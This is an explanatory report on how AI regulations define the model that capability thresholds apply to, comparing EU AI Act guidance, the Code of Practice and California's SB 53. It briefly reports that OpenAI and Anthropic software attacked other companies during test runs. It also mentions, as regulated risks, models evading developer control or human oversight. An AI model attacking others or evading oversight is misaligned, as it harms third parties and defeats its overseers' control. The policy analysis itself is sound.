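# Capability thresholds in AI regulation: whether they apply to a class of models or to each deployment

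## What a threshold can apply to: models, versions and deployments

A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in a law or a developer's own safety framework, at which the developer of an AI model must take extra precautions. The ability is usually one that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The precautions may include guarding the model more closely, testing it further, restricting who can use it, or withholding it from release. Anyone writing such a rule must decide what counts as "a model", which is difficult because developers now offer the same trained model in several forms.

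In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in those fields. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A rule might cover any model able to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. If "able" refers to what the weights can do, the rule would cover both products, and would have covered the model before Anthropic released either of them. If "able" refers to what a customer can get out of a product, the rule may cover Mythos and miss Fable. The wording allows both readings, so drafters have to specify which one they mean.

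### One set of weights, many deployments

A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which the developer repeatedly exposes the model to data and the numbers change in response. The model's architecture defines which numbers act on which inputs, and in what order.

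Pre-training is the long first run on a broad mass of data. Post-training is the work that follows, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler put the computation for fine-tuning at around 1 percent of pre-training in the usual case, and at about 14 percent in the largest case they knew, leaving aside one small robotics model. The gains can be out of all proportion to that cost. By the estimates they cite, post-training enhancements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. (The cost percentages date from 2024, and nobody should assume that they describe current practice.)

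Developing a model produces many usable versions of it. Developers save snapshots during training, and some keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for testing. A model version is one form of a model with its own fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Two versions may have different weights, for example because one had extra fine-tuning, or they may have the same weights but different tools or safeguards outside the model.

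*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions in documents from governments and other organisations were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and the rest of the system begins. The review screened 896 academic papers, analysed 37 of them, and covered more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that an AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and whatever else the builder connects to them.

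On this test, the weights belong to the model, and so does an adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that a developer attaches to a frozen model. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the database that the model searches, and the setting that controls how random its answers are belong to the system. Output filters are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues treat them as system components when discussing European law, but their framework identifies a model by its trained parameters, and many filters are trained. Under that framework, trained parts form a single model only when they cannot do the job separately, so a filter that can run by itself would be a second model inside the same system.

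The distinction between a model and its deployment matters for safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which builds the refusals into the weights, or it can put a filter in front of the model, which runs on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filter.

A deployment is a particular version made available to particular users, inside or outside the developer, with given tools, limits and safeguards. The same weights can be deployed in a public chat product, a paid interface for programmers, a coding agent that runs commands on a user's computer, a restricted service for approved laboratories, and an internal service for the developer's research staff. This section does not treat agents as a separate category, because the European Commission's service desk for the EU AI Act advises that an agent will typically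 contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it has some form of interface. A deployment can also contain more than one model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Fable 5 passed some risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Drafters can take little guidance from industry usage here, because companies often use "model" for the whole bundle. Sun and colleagues trace how the terms have shifted in the companies' own documents. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

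### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Rules also differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A capability threshold is a level of ability. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, it might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage.

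Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly as reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would state how much risk it would accept, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then make its decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. Koessler and colleagues also point out that in 2023 OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for thresholds it had defined by capability.

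Compute, capability and risk attach to different things. Compute is a property of a training run, so every version that descends from the same pre-training shares that part of the count, whatever filters the developer adds later. Capability is a property of a model as tested, with the prompts and tools that the testers supplied, and fine-tuning can change it. Some evaluations measure how well people do with the model's help, so their results also depend on the users. Risk depends on much that lies outside the model, such as how many malicious people can reach it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A filtered public product and an unfiltered one for vetted users can therefore have the same training compute and the same underlying ability but pose different risks. The choice of what to measure largely determines what a rule classifies, but a drafter can still choose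 whether to have the model tested with its safeguards on or off.

Governments have mostly chosen compute thresholds, set at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Capability thresholds appear chiefly in developers' own frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also describes this division. Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips it has and how long it plans to run them, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. In a calculation by Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips. They estimate that the computation alone would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic 2024 prices, so a compute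 threshold also tends to spare small companies and universities.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on regulating the most capable models, compares when the quantities used in thresholds become known. A developer can estimate compute while still drawing up the budget. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. A duty to protect the weights from theft during training can therefore hardly depend on a test that the developer runs afterwards.

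Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) similarly argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that if a rule is to cover development as well as release, developers must be able to tell before they build a model whether the rule will cover it. They therefore defined frontier AI models as those that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them yet. They suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as one simple way to identify such models, but said that none of the approaches they had considered seemed fully satisfying.

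Training compute is a simple measure available early, but it is only loosely connected to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's training loss (its error at prediction), lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Better algorithms also make the same ability achievable with less compute. Heim and Koessler therefore use the compute threshold only to identify the models whose developers must notify the regulator and run tests. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer needs. More recent work doesn't support compute as a final test either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds only as a pre-screen at the training stage.

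### What the rule classifies and what the duties apply to

Classification is the decision that a rule covers a given model, version or deployment. The duties that follow need not apply to the same thing, though people often confuse what a rule classifies with what its duties apply to. For example, a law can classify a model once, based on its training, and then set different requirements for each product that contains it.

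In outline, the EU AI Act classifies a model as one of the most capable general-purpose models, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Notification concerns the model as a whole, and the security duty applies wherever the developer stores the weights. Mitigation, however, can vary between products. Sun and colleagues note that the Act's code of practice lists input and output filters and staged access among the suitable measures, and these are parts of a system rather than of the model itself.

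Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market must still meet the duties for models, as well as those for systems. Anthropic similarly assessed the biological capabilities of the shared model, then set safeguards for each release.

Sun and colleagues discuss two cases in which the distinction between a model and the application built on it mattered. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. This remedy applied to the service, although the complaint was about the model, and any personal data that the weights had absorbed may well have stayed there. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat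 of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the components they had added had drawn out the obscene output.

For classification itself, rules and proposals use four main units.

| Unit | What the rule treats as one item | A measure that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | All models or versions that share a training run, an amount of compute or a level of ability | Training compute |
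| Version | One form of a model, with its own fine-tuning, tools or safeguards | Capability tests on that form |
| Deployment | One version as particular users receive it, with given tools, limits and safeguards | Estimated risk, or number of users |
| Company | The developer, together with all its models | Revenue or number of employees |

Of these units, the model class has the most flexible boundaries. Heim and Koessler in effect treat a model and its minor variations as one class, since they advise against repeating capability tests for every minor variation of a model the developer has already evaluated. They would repeat the tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines its class by relative performance, including both models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A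 model can drop out of that class without changing if its competitors improve.

Thresholds on companies are common in other fields. American workplace-safety rules, for example, excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records. A law can also set thresholds on more than one unit, for instance by covering a model only if it exceeds a compute threshold and its developer exceeds a revenue threshold.

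International commitments have so far left the choice open. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks from "a model or system", which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company could therefore keep the promise by classifying either its models or its products.

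## How the EU AI Act defines the model it classifies

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI to the model, whereas the Seoul commitments let companies choose whether to classify models or products. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, interprets "model" to include almost everything a developer makes from one large training run. A developer can't remove a model from the category these duties cover by adding a filter or releasing a milder version.

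Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* of 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that prefers a narrower reading of "model" can expect to defend it in court.

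### Three definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under their own name.

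The definition contains no number, and a small developer would struggle to tell from it whether the law covered its model. The European Commission therefore added a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The rule of thumb can be wrong in either direction, because classification ultimately depends on the model's actual abilities. The Commission would not count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, because it performs one narrow task. It would count a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if that model turned out to be unusually general.

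Article 3(64) of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This sets the threshold relative to other models, without specifying any particular ability such as hacking or weapons development. Developers' own frameworks, by contrast, usually describe something a model could help a person do.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain (the companies that build on the model and on one another's products). The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Although reach is part of this definition, the most common way for a model to enter the systemic-risk category depends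 on its training compute and not on its reach.

### The two routes in Article 51

A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (a "systemic-risk model") meets either of two conditions in Article 51(1). The capability condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities. The designation condition is that the Commission has decided, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Classification brings the evaluation, mitigation and security duties outlined earlier, and removes the exemptions from documentation duties that the Act gives to open-source models.

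The Commission may use delegated acts, which fill in or adjust the details of a law, to specify benchmarks and other tools for testing whether a model meets the capability condition. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it, including fine-tuning, exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained efficiently can meet the capability condition without reaching the threshold for the compute presumption. Suppose a company matches the best models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On the wording of Article 51, its model has high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission considers a model classified from the moment it meets either condition. But under the Commission's guidelines, until a delegated act adds other triggers, a company must notify the Commission only when its model reaches the compute threshold or when it modifies somebody else's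 classified model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself. The law may therefore cover the efficient model without requiring anyone to report it, and in practice the Commission would probably have to find and designate it.

**Notification.** Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, because later training can take the model over it. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describe how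 the provider reached it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises including any other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use. It then considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds 10^25.

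Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change as models improve. A new model that would have ranked among the best two years ago may therefore have a good case against classification today. The 10^25 presumption stays the same until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, it should apply to more models that are much less capable than the most advanced ones, and their providers will have reason to use Article 52(2).

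It is harder to contest the classification of an ageing model, because the Commission judges a provider's arguments by the state of the field at the time of notification. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The guidelines describe no such procedure for a model that was classified under the compute presumption and has since fallen behind.

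Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the capability condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially or prove wrong, and the Commission may then reverse the decision.

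**Designation.** The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The European Commission describes this power as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
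- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, which include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's impact on the market through its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

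The last two criteria concern deployment. A moderately capable model could be classified as a systemic-risk model because thousands of companies had built on it, but the Commission would have much less reason to act if the same weights had stayed in a laboratory. Even then, the Commission would be classifying the model, not the products built on it. Article 52(6), in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets.

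### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Developers compress models, merge the weights of several into one, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and use each result to make the next. The Commission therefore identifies each model by its large pre-training run. The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

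On this reading, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, are one model. A version that Anthropic fine-tuned further from the same pre-training run would also be part of that model, even with different weights and a new version number. A provider can't avoid the category by renaming a model or splitting it into several products.

Because the unit is so broad, a model's abilities may change a great deal while its classification stays the same. To address this, the Act requires providers to keep the documentation current and to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Since the Act does not classify versions separately, a stronger version of a model already in the category does not trigger a new classification decision, and the provider has to notice that the risk has grown.

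The broad reading can also favour a provider. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extra time to the model throughout its lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving an old base model could apparently claim the later deadline for each new version. A competitor that pre-trained an equally capable model from scratch and released it in 2026 would not get the extra time.

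Whether fine-tuning creates a new model also depends on who does it. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, states that developers can fine-tune models "into new models". The Commission applies this to downstream modifiers, who become providers of a new model only if they change the original significantly. Its rough test for a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The same large fine-tuning run therefore continues the old model if the original developer carries it out, but creates a new one if an independent company does.

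### Why safeguards do not change the classification

The European Commission does not accept safeguards, such as filters and access limits that prevent misuse, as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk category. This applies both to safeguards the provider has already built and to those it only plans to build. The Commission reasons that a model ranking among the best still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks under Article 55(1).

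This position avoids a circularity in which good filters would take a model out of the category and so end the provider's legal duty to check that the filters still worked. But it leaves little room for the second kind of rebuttal, in which a provider admits high-impact capabilities but denies systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges that a model might lack systemic risk "for other reasons", but the guidelines give no example of a reason that would succeed.

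Anthropic offered an earlier Claude Mythos model only to selected and vetted partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats this restriction as an example of the staged access and vetted use that EU guidance recommends for reducing systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, the restriction would help Anthropic carry out its duties but would not affect whether it had them.

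### "Model" in the Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

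That chapter needed a more precise vocabulary than the Act provides, because a company has to know which version of a model to test. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues recognise in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that one model may exist in many versions, and they give "model" two meanings, depending on the task.

When a company assesses or mitigates systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, equally advanced ones with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A company that tested only its filtered public product would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights. If it tested only an unfiltered internal version, it could miss problems that come from having millions of users. Anthropic's assessment would cover the public Fable, the restricted Mythos, and any internal version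 without safeguards.

When a company compares models, "model" means a single version. Benchmark scores and safeguards belong to particular versions, so a comparison between two families of versions would have no definite result.

Samwald and colleagues state that the chapter concerns models and not AI systems, but its risk assessment also covers deployment. Signatories should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee these. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk also includes access to tools, the method of release, the number of users, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

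### When one assessment serves for another model

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market and again when certain later changes occur. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. Appendix 2 also lets a signatory use work on one model for another, through what the chapter calls "similarly safe or safer models".

The company first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that completed the full process with acceptable risks and whose report has reached the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the chapter, it is assumed to know enough about its own models and about any model for which it has all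 the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
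- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Under the chapter, every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company might rely on an older model's assessment for manipulation and still need to assess the new model for cyber offence.

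Because the third condition includes safeguards, one version of a model can qualify when another with the same weights does not. If Mythos had completed a full assessment and its risks were acceptable, Fable could probably qualify by comparison, since it has the same abilities and stricter filters. Qualifying Mythos by comparison with Fable would be much harder to justify in biology and cybersecurity, where Mythos has looser safeguards.

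Appendix 2 comes close to following Heim and Koessler's advice against retesting every minor variation. Its weakest part is the provision for older models, which lets a model released before July 2025 serve as a reference although nobody has assessed it under the code. The drafters presumably thought a new model no more capable than those already in public use would add little danger. That is reasonable for harms that would have shown up by now, but less so for rare and severe ones.

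A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

### When a model is on the market

The duties fall on a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Any channel counts, and the European Commission's examples include software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps. Since only the first supply counts and all the provider's versions form one model, a second product made from the same weights is presumably not a second placing on the market.

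The list also includes a model that runs only inside a company, if the company needs the model to supply its customers or if using it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that runs its customer service on an unreleased model might well meet this test.

Recital 97 appears to go further for the most capable models. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as being on the market, except when the use is purely internal. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that this exception applies only if the internal processes are not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model is not a systemic-risk model. A systemic-risk model therefore seems to count as on the market even when its provider uses it only in-house.

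The 2025 guidelines do not repeat that point in their list, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before release. A company whose best unreleased model only assists its own researchers could therefore find support for either answer. This matters because models can do damage before release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have had to admit that their software attacked other companies during test runs. There is some oversight before release, since signatories of the code have promised to assess risks during development too, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

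### High-risk systems and intended use

The Act's rules on high-risk AI, by contrast, apply to systems and classify them by their intended use. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI for listed uses in sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration.

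Suppose two companies build on the same model, one to rank job applicants and the other to suggest recipes. The recruitment system would normally be high-risk and the recipe system would not, but the model's own classification is the same in both. A model of any capability can be part of either kind of system. Mondaq compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine, which other firms could fit to civilian or military aircraft.

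A company has some control over a classification based on intended use, since it can decide not to sell a product for recruitment. The provider of a systemic-risk model has no such choice, because the Commission is concerned with what the model could do in products that nobody has designed yet. The high-risk duties also start later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

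### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to mitigate risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

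The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

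Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports, so a model's classification already affects what the AI Office asks its provider. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

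The AI Office is small for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff. One practical advantage of a broad definition of "model" is that the office can track one classification for each large pre-training run, instead of one for every product and version.

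The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII or changed the 10^25 figure by delegated act. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has 60 members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in a category for services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. That decision classified a service by its audience and did not settle the status of any model behind it.

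The Digital Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review. The Commission's official page for the guidelines still has the July 2025 text. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has also published answers to common questions about the model definitions and the compute threshold. The Commission may yet rely less on compute, which it called an imperfect proxy in the guidelines. It also said there that it might consider benchmarks when deciding which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents six expert studies on assessing general-purpose models, one of which proposes a framework for categorising them.

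## How American laws define the covered model and developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three identify those models by training compute, as the EU's presumption does. Their definitions contain no capability test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, but the state laws have no equivalent power. Capability matters only later, in a safety document that the largest developers must publish and for which they choose their own thresholds.

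### The definitions in SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Four of its definitions, in the text published by Counsel Stack, build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.
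- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computation.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer because of a model, and its revenue determines how much more the law requires of it. It can become one on the first day of a training run. But unlike EU law, SB 53 doesn't require the company to notify the government at that point, and most of the company's duties begin when it deploys the model or uses it internally.

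Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Publishing a model's weights for download counts, but giving access mainly for development or evaluation does not, as when an outside group tests an unreleased model. Under this definition, Anthropic would have deployed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, since vetted customers are third parties.

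### Duties on the company, the release and internal use

The largest duty applies to the company. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that applies to its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and governs itself. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

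Other duties arise with each release. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the requirement.

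SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the company's framework to explain how the company decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. The law thus falls between the European Commission's broad reading, in which everything from one pre-training run is the same model, and an approach that treats every version as a separate item. Suppose Anthropic had released only Fable and then, six months later, offered the same weights with looser filters as Mythos. Anthropic's own criteria would largely determine whether that required a new report, because the statute does not specify whether a modification has to change the weights.

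Separate rules cover internal use. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must describe how the company reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally". A smaller frontier developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to publish a transparency report or send summaries.

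Revenue considerably changes what SB 53 requires of a developer. A start-up with $200 million in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell access to it. SB 53 would require the start-up to list the languages the model supports, but not to set a capability threshold or publish the results of any dangerous-capability tests. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents, and it could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

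### What the framework must say about capability thresholds

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for identifying whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers. The framework must also describe how the developer applies mitigations based on the results of these assessments, and how it reviews both the assessments and the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy the model.

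The statute specifies the harm that these thresholds are meant to anticipate. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
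- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A model would not pose a catastrophic risk just by repeating what is in a chemistry textbook.

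Before a company has a threshold it can test, it must still decide whom the model is helping, how much help is too much, which test results would count, and whether to run the tests with safeguards on or off. One developer could set its biological threshold at meaningful help to a novice making a known agent, another could set it at help to experts designing a new one, and both could comply with SB 53. The statute has developers assess capabilities and then apply mitigations based on the results. That order fits best with testing the underlying ability before adding safeguards, but the statute doesn't require developers to test that way.

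The thresholds have legal force because the company must comply with its own framework and must not mislead the public about its compliance. This gives a cautious legal department some reason to prefer vague, high thresholds, since precise, low ones create more ways to break the law. A company can also raise a threshold later if it publishes the change and a justification.

### What earlier drafts of SB 53 required

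The California legislature considered a version of the bill that covered more models and required developers to disclose more about their thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this version in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

In that draft, a company became a "large developer" by training one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties extended to its foundation models generally. The company had to explain in its safety protocol which models it excluded, if any, and why they posed no material catastrophic risk. A small model specialised in virology could have been covered because its developer had also trained a much larger one. Under the final law, the framework and reporting duties apply to that small model only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold.

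The July draft also defined "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. The committee's amendments would have required each developer to publish its thresholds for these capabilities, how it would assess whether a model had reached them, and what it would do if one had. Each transparency report would have had to state whether the model had reached a threshold. The first time a model reached one would have been a "critical safety incident", which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

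The committee argued that thresholds are more informative than a description of testing procedures. It cited two model cards as examples. In one, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Outside experts could also test a model against a published threshold to check the developer's account.

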